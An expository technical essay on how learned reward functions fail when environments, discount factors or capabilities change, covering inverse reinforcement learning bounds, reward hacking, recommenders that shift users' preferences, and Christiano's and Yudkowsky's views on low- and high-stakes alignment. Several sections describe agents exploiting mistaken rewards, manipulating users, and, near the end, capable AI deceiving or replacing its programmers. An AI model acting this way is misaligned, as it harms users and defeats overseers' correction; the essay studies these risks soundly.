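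Their remedy is to measure how different the two training environments are, using the second principal angle, θ₂, because the first is always zero. If both experts fall at most ε̂ short of the best behaviour under the learned reward, the loss under any new dynamics is at most

ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2)).

An angle of 60 degrees gives a bound about 90 times smaller than an angle of 6 degrees. In a test on a windy grid, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. As the wind grew stronger, the angle θ₂ increased, and the learned reward transferred better to a south wind and to a grid with relabelled actions.

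The bound covers any dynamics, but its constants are huge. If rewards are at most 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the randomness bonus has a weight of 1, one factor is exp(20), or about 485 million. It grows further as the expert becomes less random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and that the conditions are worst-case sufficient conditions. The result is therefore more useful for choosing between pairs of training environments than for predicting the loss after a particular change.

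### Choosing where to learn

Demonstrations take time, so it helps to collect them where they are most informative. In the method of Villin and colleagues, the learner chooses which of several available environments the expert should demonstrate in next. It tries each in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the one expected to reveal most about the reward directions that are still uncertain. They prove that the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are.

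For an environment outside that set, the bound has a second term, which depends on how strongly the best behaviour there relies on directions that none of the available environments reveals. The machine that catches fire in its new building is an extreme case of this reliance. More demonstrations don't reduce the second term, and only adding a different training environment can.

They tested this on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 available environments. When the environments were equivalent, meaning that rewards transferred perfectly between them, all the methods did about equally well, and copying the expert remained competitive with learning a reward. As the environments became more diverse, methods that learned in only one environment stopped improving. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations, in hundredths of a unit of reward.

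| Method | Training environments all about equally different | Some much more different than others |
|---|---|---|
| Learner chooses the environment | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Learner takes each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

A learned reward does not always transfer better than the behaviour it came from. A reward learned in one environment did worse on unseen dynamics than a copied policy. Fu and colleagues found the opposite with a four-legged robot, but their successful reward could depend only on the state, while the rewards in the first comparison could also depend on the action.

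In a further test with 100 mazes, a learner that chose the maze for each demonstration needed only 20 demonstrations to match one that took the mazes in turn and saw 100. The first learner often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that no reachable cell is worth more than another.

Human comparisons have the same limits as demonstrations. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves the weights ambiguous if another environment allows trade-offs between features that never arise in the first. Suppose every appliance in the old kitchen makes a minute of noise for each minute that it uses electricity. A person who dislikes noise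 and one who dislikes electricity bills would rank every plan the same way. If the kitchen had a silent electric hob, they would rank some plans differently.

The paper also finds that the best kind of feedback depends on the number of queries. With five queries, demonstrations narrowed the set of possible rewards most, because each one shows that a plan beats many alternatives. With unlimited queries, comparisons narrowed it most, because people can also rank plans that no expert would follow.

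Larian and colleagues then have a teacher who knows the true reward choose a small set of environments that together expose as many of these trade-offs as possible, and then choose the feedback to give in each. They generated 50 layouts of a 6-by-6 grid and 50 of a maze with lava, and held out 10 of each for testing. The learned rewards led to no regret on the held-out grids and almost none on the held-out lava mazes. Spreading the same number of queries at random across the layouts left more regret. The teacher needed about 4 to 12 environments on average, depending on the task and the type of feedback. This is good evidence that a few well-chosen environments can cover a whole family of them. But the held-out layouts came from the same generator as the training ones, and in practice the teacher may not know the numerical reward or the dynamics of the training environments.

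### Measuring the worst case

A designer can still calculate how much harm the remaining ambiguity could do in a particular deployment. Lazzati and Metelli's rule, which picks the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across the feasible set, also works for a new environment. They call this loss the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for the intended use. If it is zero, the remaining ambiguity is harmless in that deployment, however many rewards still fit the evidence.

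In the earlier example, the oven takes five steps instead of three. If toast is worth 6 and the observer knows only that the cake is worth between 8.23 and 15, the cake from the slower oven is worth between 4.86 and 8.86 after discounting. A robot that always bakes loses at most 6 − 4.86 = 1.14, and a robot that always makes toast loses at most 2.86. Baking 71 per cent of the time reduces the worst-case loss to about 0.81. An algorithm that picked 8.23 from the feasible set as the cake's value and optimised for it would make toast and could lose 2.86.

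Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method on a different task, estimating how strongly a person prefers one driving policy to another. After six pieces of feedback, the possible answers ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. Choosing the middle, 0.2, guaranteed an error of at most 0.82, whereas using an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have led to an error of 1.64. The true answer was 0.39, so the actual error was 0.19. The algorithm they analyse is for this kind of comparison, and they leave many other uses, some harder to compute, to future work.

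The worst case also shows where more evidence would help. Suppose the observer knows only that a fire in the machine that catches fire one time in a hundred is worth between −1,000 and 1,000. Using the machine is worth between −9.01 and 10.99, compared with 0.5 for z, and no policy can guarantee a loss below about 5. If a judge's feedback establishes that a fire is worth −100, the agent takes z, and the worst-case loss falls to zero.

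## Do the agent's own actions count as a change?

So far, the changes have come from outside the agent, as when a builder swapped the doors or an engineer adjusted the machine. An agent's own behaviour can also take it beyond its training data, in three ways.

- The agent visits states that the demonstrator never visited, in a kitchen where nothing has changed. The robot that spills the batter does this.
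- The agent can do things that the demonstrator could not. If only the robot can rewire the oven, the demonstrations contain no evidence about rewired ovens.
- The agent alters how the world or other people respond. The family may stop cooking because the robot always bakes, or come to like burnt cake.

Extra actions count as a shift, but a spill caused by the robot's own imperfect planning does not. It is harder to say whether the family counts as one, because that depends on whether the dynamics already include the family's habits.

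### One larger environment

We can rewrite any change of dynamics as no change at all. Add a variable c, the *context*, to the state, with c = 0 for the old kitchen and c = 1 for the new one. Then define a single set of dynamics,

P((s′, c) | (s, c), a) = P_c(s′ | s, a),

where P₀ holds the old kitchen's probabilities and P₁ the new kitchen's. These combined dynamics never change. All the training data come from c = 0, and deployment starts in c = 1. New actions fit in too, as actions that exist in both contexts but do nothing when c = 0. If the agent can cause the change itself, one of its actions moves c from 0 to 1.

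Whether there is a shift therefore depends on how much of the world we count as part of the state. We can describe the swapped doors as a shift, or as a corridor with a switch that nobody flipped during training. Under either description, the training data doesn't include the agent's current situation, so the substantive question is which situations the data covers. Choosing where an expert should demonstrate, as in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then means choosing which contexts to visit.

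The rewriting also turns a change of dynamics into a change of starting state, but not the easy kind that Skalse and Abate described. In the larger environment, no action by the expert leads from c = 0 to c = 1, so even a softmax expert's recordings contain no information about the new kitchen.

Once c is part of the state, the reward can also depend on it. What the training data determine about the person's reward carries over if that reward is the same in both contexts, but none of it does if the reward may differ. Suppose experts at several different odds have shown that outcome x of the two-outcome machine is worth 2 and outcome y is worth 0. A reward with those values when c = 0, and −8 and 10 when c = 1, fits this evidence equally well. The results that let two environments identify a reward don't apply either, because they require both experts to have the same reward. Behaviour in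 one context cannot test that assumption, and it can be false, since someone who likes x may not like it from a machine that the agent has tampered with.

Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, examined the related question of whether different ships need different rewards, using data from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo and tanker vessels over nine Arctic shipping seasons. One model learned a single reward for all ships from the route, the sea ice, the weather and the type of vessel. Another added a hidden variable that it inferred for each ship. On ships kept out of training, a flexible shared reward improved the prediction score by 50.9 per cent over a simple linear one, and adding the hidden variable then made the score 16.5 per cent worse. Most of the apparent differences between ships came from conditions that the shared reward already took into account.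 This supports sharing a reward across the conditions the ships met, but it isn't evidence about conditions in which none of them sailed.

### An agent that tilts the odds

The machine from the earlier example produces x or y with equal probability, and the learned reward is −8 for x and 10 for y. Unlike the demonstrator, the agent now has a lever that raises the probability of y to 90 per cent, with a penalty of 1 for using it.

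| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the machine alone and use it | 1 | 1 |
| Tilt the machine and use it | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 − 1 = −0.8 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−8) − 1 = 7.2 |

The agent tilts the machine, and the person loses 1.8. When the engineer changed the odds, the learned reward led to a bad response to a change that would have happened anyway. Here the agent pulls the lever only because the learned reward is wrong about y, and an agent with the true reward would have left it alone. The agent would accept a penalty of up to 7.2 for pulling the lever, and at that penalty the person would lose 8.

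The agent also chooses the direction of the change. Suppose the lever can tilt the odds to 90 per cent in favour of either outcome. If the learned reward for y is v, the reward for x must be 2 − v to fit the training data. Tilting towards y then has a learned value of 0.8v − 0.8, which exceeds 1 when v is above 2.25. By the same calculation, the agent tilts towards x when v is below −0.25. It leaves the machine alone only when v is between those two numbers. Otherwise, it tilts towards the outcome that the learned reward overrates.

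If the demonstrator had had the same lever and declined to use it, the observer could have ruled out every value of v outside that range, including 10. Under all the remaining rewards, the agent would do best to leave the lever alone. A softmax demonstrator would reveal even more. If the lever tilted only towards y, and z were the other option, this person would pull it about 9 per cent of the time. If the person cares only about the outcomes and the cost, that percentage fixes their values at 2 and 0.

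*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reports a similar flaw in a reward model trained on an expert's steps in a small grid, where covering a goal block earned a reward of 1. The learned reward would have sent an agent towards an object that destroys goals. But errors outside the training data do not always cause harm. With a second goal block added, the learned reward gave distorted values but still produced a good policy.

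### Training a fresh agent on an old reward

An agent can also fail when there is no lever and the environment stays the same. When a reward model is trained on people's comparisons of clips, the agent that produces the clips usually learns alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the finished reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch in the same environment. If the model had captured the task, the new agent should have done about as well as the original.

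McKinney and colleagues used simulated judges with a known true reward. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they learned ten reward models at each training budget and trained five new agents on each model. Raising the original agent's budget from 1 million to 8 million steps, with the same number of comparisons, improved that agent but made the new agents worse. With the larger budget, most of the clips showed good running. The researchers suspect that this left the reward model with too little evidence about clumsy movement, which is how every new agent starts.

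Their second environment had two rooms joined by a small doorway, with a reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents seldom went to the outer room, so the comparisons barely constrained its rewards, and the reward models sometimes gave it spuriously high values. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, scoring near zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as its original in a test with 20 random seeds. The averaging barely affected the original agents, so the difference would not have shown in their scores. Both environments had simple rewards, and a larger budget did no significant harm in the small discrete environments.

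McKinney and colleagues point out that the failure matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a different kind of agent, but not to someone who can keep the original agent.

Training a fresh agent can also work better. In the Arctic study, new agents trained on the frozen flexible rewards reached about 59 per cent of held-out goals, while a policy trained together with one of those rewards reached 4.2 per cent. However, a reward that passes one test may fail another. When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues generated complete routes directly from the same flexible rewards, the routes were 12 to 14 times too long. The simple linear reward gave the most realistic routes but was the worst for training new agents.

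One remedy is to collect human comparisons of what the agent does after it has been optimised. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) takes this approach. A designer writes a rough reward and trains an agent on it. People compare the agent's behaviour with that of a safe reference policy, the algorithm learns a correction to the reward, and the cycle repeats. When the rough reward ranks two clips wrongly, the algorithm could fix the ranking by raising the better clip's reward or lowering the worse one's. It favours lowering, on the assumption that designers' mistakes usually give too much reward. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the test of training new agents, performance stayed near-optimal in three environments, though one deteriorated with many more training steps.

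### Stronger optimisation

A learned reward's accuracy on the training data is a poor predictor of what a strong optimiser will do. Suppose the reward is too high by 100 in a state that makes up one step in 10,000 of the data. This adds only 0.01 to the average error, but an agent that finds the state may spend all its time there. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) identify this shift in the states the agent visits during optimisation as the main reason why a reward with low error can produce a policy with high regret. They prove that a low enough error guarantees low regret in the worst case, but that no fixed level of error is enough in general.

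Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measure the effect for language models. They ask how much true reward a developer can gain from M comparisons while keeping the model within a *divergence* K of its earlier version, where divergence measures how far the probabilities of its responses have moved. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The gain is at most

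σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The second limit comes from coverage. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data give no evidence that any other response is better or worse than average. The developer can therefore do no better than pick the best compared response that suits the prompt. The expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve grows only as √(2 log n). At that rate, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by about 40 per cent, and doubling the limit would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion, comparisons.

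Aouad and colleagues replaced the human judge with a reward model of 70 billion parameters in their experiments. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, and for each of 128 new prompts picked the response that the small model scored highest among up to 8,192 candidates. They varied the number of candidates to find the peak in true reward. For the smallest model, growth in √(log M) accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in that peak. The same form still accounted for about 95 per cent when simulated judging errors reversed a third of the choices.

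Some of this shortfall is ordinary error from limited data rather than ambiguity in the strict sense, but the distinction makes no practical difference for responses that nobody compares.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises an approximate reward for outcomes. In their example, a humanoid robot whose joints are controlled by a randomly initialised network falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly initialised reward rearranges the world into whatever scores highest, which may look nothing like the world we know. They prove that under certain conditions a safe reward would require an impractically large amount of information about what people want, while simple or random behaviour stays safe. The conclusion depends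 on assuming that most of the outcomes a capable agent could aim for are much worse than the present. Under that assumption, ambiguity can be disastrous without any outside change to the environment, because the agent is competent enough to reach outcomes that nobody has rated.

### When people respond to the agent

A recommendation system can predict clicks better by improving its predictions or by making its users more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave the name *auto-induced distributional shift* to a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A crash predictor trained in summer undergoes an ordinary shift when it is used on snowy roads. When its collision alarm makes drivers brake, the shift is auto-induced, and in this case welcome. "Predict clicks accurately" and "predict the clicks of users as they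 are now" are equivalent goals while the users stay the same, but they diverge once the system can change its users.

Designers often try to remove the incentive by making the system ignore the future. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this works in a game where an agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next step. An agent that considers only the present should never cooperate, and simple learning algorithms behaved this way. They then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with altered versions of the best. With large populations, the agents often cooperated, because selection favoured copies that had given up points earlier to gain more later. A standard algorithm called Q-learning, also set to ignore the future, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs.

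They then simulated a news recommender in which showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked the recommendations gradually left. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests faster and further. When they compared systems at the same accuracy, they found extra drift in interests only above 60 per cent accuracy, so a test on less accurate systems would have missed it. Moving each copy between separate environments, so that it could not benefit from its own influence, largely solved the problem in the simple game but not in the recommender. Because the simulation had drift built in, it shows how training can increase drift but doesn't measure how much drift real recommenders cause.

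*Performative reinforcement learning* studies environments that depend on the policy in use. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) points out that other work on changing environments usually assumes that the changes don't depend on the policy. Suppose a navigation app sends a fraction q of drivers down a back road, where the trip takes 10 + 20q minutes, and the rest down a main road, where it always takes 20. If the developers retrain the app on current traffic each week, it may send everyone down the back road one week, which makes the trip take 30 minutes, and then send everyone back to the main road the next. At q = 0.5 both roads take 20 minutes, so retraining gives no reason to change. A policy that is optimal in the environment it creates, like this one, is called *performatively stable*. But the average trip would take only 18.75 minutes at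 q = 0.25.

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under certain conditions, repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the objective includes a term that prevents abrupt changes. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, extend the approach to environments that take time to adjust. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the earlier methods all find a stable policy instead of the best one.

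Reward ambiguity makes the app's problem worse. A driver who takes the back road when it is quiet may want short trips or like the back road, and the demonstrations fit both rewards. If every car uses a reward for the back road, they all take it, and the average trip takes 30 minutes. No single driver's demonstrations could have included that traffic jam, because it takes many cars to cause one.

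### People whose preferences change

An agent may also change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob rates this at −100 now but would rate it at 100 afterwards. A system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives over time gets −100 once and 100 at every later step, so the total is positive from the third step.

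Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a change that the person cannot reverse. If the horizon is long enough and the best average reward is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy causes the change. Short horizons can also cause problems, because clickbait can bring immediate reward and lose users' trust only later.

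We could use the larger-environment construction here and make Bob's state of mind part of the state. The dynamics are then fixed, but the reward differs by context, and someone has to decide which Bob rates each step. Letting the current Bob do it is the rule that led to the influence. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules:

| Whose ratings count | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Influence often pays |
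| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The system may lock in old preferences or make the later person miserable |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system cannot help them develop better preferences, and harmful influence is still possible |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
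| The person at each moment, looking one step ahead | The system is less capable and can still influence people |
| One version of the person that the designer chooses | The designer has to make a value judgement |
| Every possible version, each of which must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The difficulty would remain even if we knew both of Bob's reward functions exactly, so it is not reward ambiguity in the usual sense, and more demonstrations would not resolve it. Carroll and colleagues also show that the influence can seem welcome in a different story with the same numbers, so we cannot identify the right rule from the mathematics alone.

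### Staying close to the demonstrations

The obvious response is to penalise the agent for departing from demonstrated behaviour. If the demonstrator could never pull the lever and the penalty forbids anything outside the demonstrations, the agent never tilts the machine. Developers usually choose a softer penalty on divergence from a reference policy. With a penalty of weight w, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of taking an action by exp(gain / w), where the gain is the increase in learned reward.

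Suppose the reference policy pulls the lever 1 per cent of the time. Under the learned reward, the gain from pulling it is 7.2 − 1 = 6.2, which is wrong. Suppose also that in another choice, an equally unusual action has a gain of 0.8 under the learned reward, which is correct.

| Penalty weight | Pulls the harmful lever | Takes the useful action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 per cent | 2.2 per cent |
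| 2 | 18 per cent | 1.5 per cent |
| 4 | 4.5 per cent | 1.2 per cent |

A penalty strong enough to make the agent rarely use the lever also makes it give up nearly all the benefit of the useful action. The penalty depends only on how unusual an action is, so it cannot distinguish a mistaken gain from a real one.

Some limit is still worth having. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a tighter limit wastes data and a looser one risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that provably stops optimising before the true reward starts to fall. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the right limit on an agent's capabilities avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. Another option is to retrain the reward model on new feedback as the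 policy changes. On the AlpacaFarm benchmark, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that exploitation of the reward model tended to decrease over successive rounds, though with diminishing gains. Restarting each round from the original model was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve, and the alternatives often failed to recover from early mistakes.

These limits also depend on a good reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that a divergence penalty can produce a good policy if the reference policy is already good enough, but that many tasks have no such policy.

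Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose penalising lost options instead of unfamiliar actions. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to the true reward and the learned one. Tilting the machine is worth (−0.8 + 7.2) / 2 = 3.2 on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward still tilts. Their penalty measures how much an action reduces what the agent could achieve under each candidate reward, compared with doing nothing, and ignores any increase. Tilting loses 1.8 under the true reward and nothing under the other, so the penalty averages 0.9. A penalty weight above about 2.4 stops the agent from tilting. They apply the penalty only when the agent chooses its next action, so the agent can begin an ambitious plan and pause to ask before a step that removes an option. The method protects the person only if the true reward is among the candidates.

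None of the divergence penalties prevents the traffic jam. A car that copies the driver exactly has zero divergence, but the road still jams when every car does this.

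## Does long or open-ended deployment make change unavoidable?

Running an agent for longer doesn't by itself change anything. If the robot bakes in the same kitchen for ten years, weighs later rewards as the expert did and never meets a state that the demonstrations missed, its task is no harder at the end than at the start. Long deployments rarely meet these conditions, because they often give the distant future more weight, and they leave time for rare events and unfamiliar tasks to turn up.

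### When the future counts for more

Suppose an agent can enter room x or room y and then stays there for good. The true reward is 1 on every later step in room y and always 0 in room x. The learned reward is correct for room y, but it gives a reward of −18 for entering room x and 2 on every later step there. The later steps have a total weight of 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9 with a discount factor of 0.9, and 99 with a discount factor of 0.99.

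| | Discount 0.9 | Discount 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Room y, either reward | 9 | 99 |
| Room x, true reward | 0 | 0 |
| Room x, learned reward | −18 + 2 × 9 = 0 | −18 + 2 × 99 = 180 |

At 0.9 the learned values are exactly right and the agent picks room y. At 0.99 it moves into the worthless room and loses 99, although the doors and rooms are unchanged.

The learned reward is the true reward plus potential shaping with Φ(x) = −20 and a discount factor of 0.9. The shaping adds 0.9 × (−20) = −18 on entering the room and 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2 for each step inside. An expert who discounts at 0.9 behaves the same way under both rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same Φ would subtract 19.8 on entry and add only 0.2 per step, which again sums to zero after discounting. The learned reward's 2 per step is therefore ten times too large for the longer horizon. Skalse and Abate use rewards like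 this one to prove that the standard models of an expert can't guarantee transfer to a new discount factor.

A shorter horizon can also do harm. With Φ(x) = +20, the learned reward gives 18 for entering room x and −2 for each later step there. That reward is safe at a discount factor of 0.99, but at 0.8 the later steps have a total weight of only 4, so room x seems to be worth 18 − 8 = 10 and room y only 4.

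Skalse and Abate presume that a small change in the discount factor has a small effect, and leave the analysis to later work. This can be false for a single badly shaped reward. With Φ(x) = −1,000, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.901 is enough to send the agent into room x. Skalse and Abate were surprised that the discount factor matters so much, because researchers usually choose it somewhat arbitrarily and often can't determine afterwards which value a policy was based on. A designer could easily change the discount factor by accident, by fitting the reward with one conventional value and planning with another.

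A longer run is also more likely to include rare events, even at the same discount factor. Suppose the kitchen has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a power cut each day. A hundred days of demonstrations have about a 1 per cent chance of including one, and ten years of baking have about a 31 per cent chance. During a power cut, the robot's treatment of a half-baked cake depends on a part of the reward for which the demonstrations probably provide no evidence.

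### A person who corrects the agent

An agent whose tasks keep changing need not make mistakes forever. Amin and colleagues prove this for an agent that serves one person and receives a demonstration only when its policy falls short by more than a margin ε. An adversary picks the tasks and can use the agent's past decisions to do so. It can change the starting states, the dynamics and the known task reward every time, but the person's own reward stays fixed.

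The agent treats each candidate for that reward as a point with one coordinate per state. Adding the same constant to every state's reward doesn't change which policy is best, so one state's reward can be set to 0. With 11 states, that leaves d = 10 unknown numbers, each between −1 and 1. The agent tracks an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains the remaining candidates.

1. Draw the smallest ellipsoid that contains every candidate.
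2. In each task, take the ellipsoid's centre as the person's reward, add the known task reward, and follow the best policy for the sum.
3. If the person doesn't object, leave the ellipsoid alone.
4. If the person objects and demonstrates a better policy, cut the ellipsoid in half through its centre. Keep the rewards that favour the demonstrated policy over the agent's at least as strongly as the centre did.
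5. Draw the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and go back to step 2.

The cut never removes the true reward. The agent chose the best policy for the centre, so the centre can't favour the person's policy, whereas the true reward favours it by more than ε. Each cut also shrinks the ellipsoid's volume, by at least 4.4 per cent when d is 10. But the volume can't shrink for ever. A reward that is within ε/2 of the true one in every coordinate is too similar to the truth to end up on the wrong side of a cut, so a small region around the true reward always survives. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

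2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε),

which is 1,064 for d = 10 and ε = 0.1. The bound grows in proportion to d² log(d/ε), which is about 460 for the same values, so the constant in front is a little over 2. It doesn't contain the number of tasks. A stricter margin of 0.01 raises it only to 1,571, whereas 20 unknown numbers instead of 10 raise it to 4,356.

Some of these mistakes are unavoidable. Amin and colleagues describe an adversary that asks about one coordinate at a time and sets the task reward so that either answer is equally likely to be right. Any learner then makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

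Amin and colleagues keep the discount factor the same in every task, but their proof uses it only to calculate how much time a policy spends in each state, so it could vary between tasks as long as the agent knew its value. In the two-room example, suppose the agent enters room x at a discount factor of 0.99 and the person shows it that room y is better. This correction rules out every Φ(x) below −11. If the discount factor later rises to 0.999, only values between −11 and about −10.1 can still mislead the agent. The reward remains ambiguous, but less and less of the ambiguity can cause harm.

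### Losses too small to correct

The mistake bound doesn't count losses of ε or less. If ε is at least 0.09, an agent that loses 0.09 on each of a million tasks receives no objections, even though its losses add up to 90,000.

Results in online inverse optimisation, a neighbouring field, limit the total shortfall instead. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trainee doctor who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees which one the senior doctor chooses. The senior doctor weighs d attributes of each treatment, such as its benefits, side effects and cost, with fixed weights that the trainee never learns. The paper's algorithm keeps the total shortfall below 13√d for any sequence of patients, however long. With ten attributes the limit is about 41, and a single recommendation can lose at most 2. At most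 about 410 recommendations can therefore lose more than 0.1 each.

The earliest regret bound for this problem grew with the square root of the number of rounds, and later ones with its logarithm. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave a fast algorithm whose bound is proportional to d and doesn't depend on the number of rounds. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) reduced that to √d, the lowest possible growth, but with a constant of about two million and no practical limit on computing time. Gupta and colleagues then brought the constant down to 13 with an algorithm that runs in reasonable time. Sakaue notes that such a bound doesn't guarantee a finite number of errors, because the learner may keep making them as long as they shrink fast enough for the total to stay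 finite.

These algorithms need more feedback than the ellipsoid method because the expert has to reveal a choice in every round, even when the learner was right. A trainee on a ward gets this feedback without extra work from the expert, but a person who has to decide every task alongside a household robot saves little effort. The ellipsoid method requires at most 1,064 demonstrations, but a person still has to judge the agent's policy in every task.

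### What the bounds take for granted

Both kinds of bound assume that the person's reward is fixed and has a known number of unknown parts. Gupta and colleagues describe an adversary that introduces a new attribute in each round and asks whether the person likes or dislikes it. Earlier rounds give no information about the answer, so every learner guesses wrongly half the time. With ten attributes, this stops after ten rounds. If new attributes kept arriving and each mattered as much as the last, the losses would grow in proportion to the length of the deployment. The same would happen if the reward could differ in every new context, which is possible once the context is part of the state.

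The person also has to notice the mistakes. Amin and colleagues suggest that a policy arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the person doesn't realise it is suboptimal. That is reasonable for a slightly dull dinner but much less so for faulty wiring. If the person had a one-in-ten chance of noticing each mistake, the expected number of mistakes could rise to 10,640, which is still finite. But if the person never notices one type of mistake, the agent can repeat it in every task, because nothing cuts the ellipsoid.

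The person also has to correct the agent properly, and showing how much time the ideal policy spends in every state is a lot to ask. When the person can only act out a single example, Amin and colleagues have them start from the state where the agent went wrong, because an example from the beginning might never reach that state. In this case the agent collects a batch of examples before each cut, which multiplies the bound by roughly 1/ε², or 100 when ε is 0.1.

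A wrong correction is worse for the ellipsoid method than for the newer ones, because once a cut has removed the true reward, no later step is designed to restore it. The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues never rules out any weights. It moves its estimate towards the expert's choice, taking shorter steps in directions it has already explored, and discards what it learned about a direction once the estimate has moved far enough along it. Its guarantee requires the expert's choice to be at least as good as the recommendation, but not the best available. Cai and colleagues also prove their bound for experts who don't optimise.

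Finally, the bounds assume that each task starts afresh, so a mistake in one has no effect on the next. If mistakes can't be undone, even a finite number may be far too many. Suppose an agent makes all 1,064 mistakes that the bound allows, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of doing permanent damage. The chance of permanent damage is then about 66 per cent.

### Cheap mistakes and final ones

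Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* considers low-stakes situations, where no handful of decisions matters much and the important thing is the system's average behavior over periods much longer than developers need to gather new data and retrain it. Shift is then no longer a serious problem, because when conditions change, the system behaves badly for a while, developers retrain it on what it now encounters, and it recovers before the losses add up to much.

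*Low stakes alignment* also states the goal as a formula. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can change the total outcome, assuming that every later decision is a good one. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before new data can affect the system. After T decisions, the system should be at most a constant multiple of

ρk√T

worse than one that did what people wanted throughout. With ρ = 0.01, k = 10 and a million decisions, the formula gives 100, or 0.0001 per decision. After 100 million decisions it gives 1,000 in total, but only 0.00001 per decision. Long deployment helps here, because the cost of learning spreads over more decisions. But if one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is the whole amount at stake and the formula permits losing all of it.

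Since ρ is defined assuming good behaviour after each decision, the total shortfall is the sum of the losses from individual decisions, and continued training reduces those losses. The square root comes from a theorem about gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. The theorem applies to simpler problems than training neural networks, so Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect something similar for them.

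Reward ambiguity can still do harm, because the argument assumes that someone can score the decisions that actually arise, including the new ones. If the developers learned a reward once and then kept retraining the agent on it, an agent at a discount factor of 0.99 would only become more reliable at entering room x. Correcting the agent requires new evidence about what the person wants. In a low-stakes setting, people have time to supply that evidence after the change, so they don't have to anticipate it.

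Christiano's assumption requires that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or take control of resources from people. Even then, if people don't understand what the systems are doing, the situation can deteriorate badly "in a thousand tiny pieces" as unnoticed mistakes accumulate over many decisions.

In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the stakes won't stay low. He expects that an AI system much more capable than people could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. Nobody could then correct it and try again, so developers would have to succeed on the "first critical try". They can't train such a system by letting it do lethal things and marking them as wrong. They have to train it while it is too weak to be dangerous, then rely on its good behaviour carrying over to conditions in which it is dangerous.

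According to MIRI, greater capability is a drastic shift because it gives the system new options, and some problems may not appear until those options exist. If an AI system can't deceive or replace its programmers, its behavior is no evidence of whether it would do so if it could. In terms of the earlier examples, a more capable agent has levers that no demonstrator had, and after it first pulls one, there may be no further chance to learn. A low number of mistakes is then not reassuring, because the first mistake may be impossible to correct.

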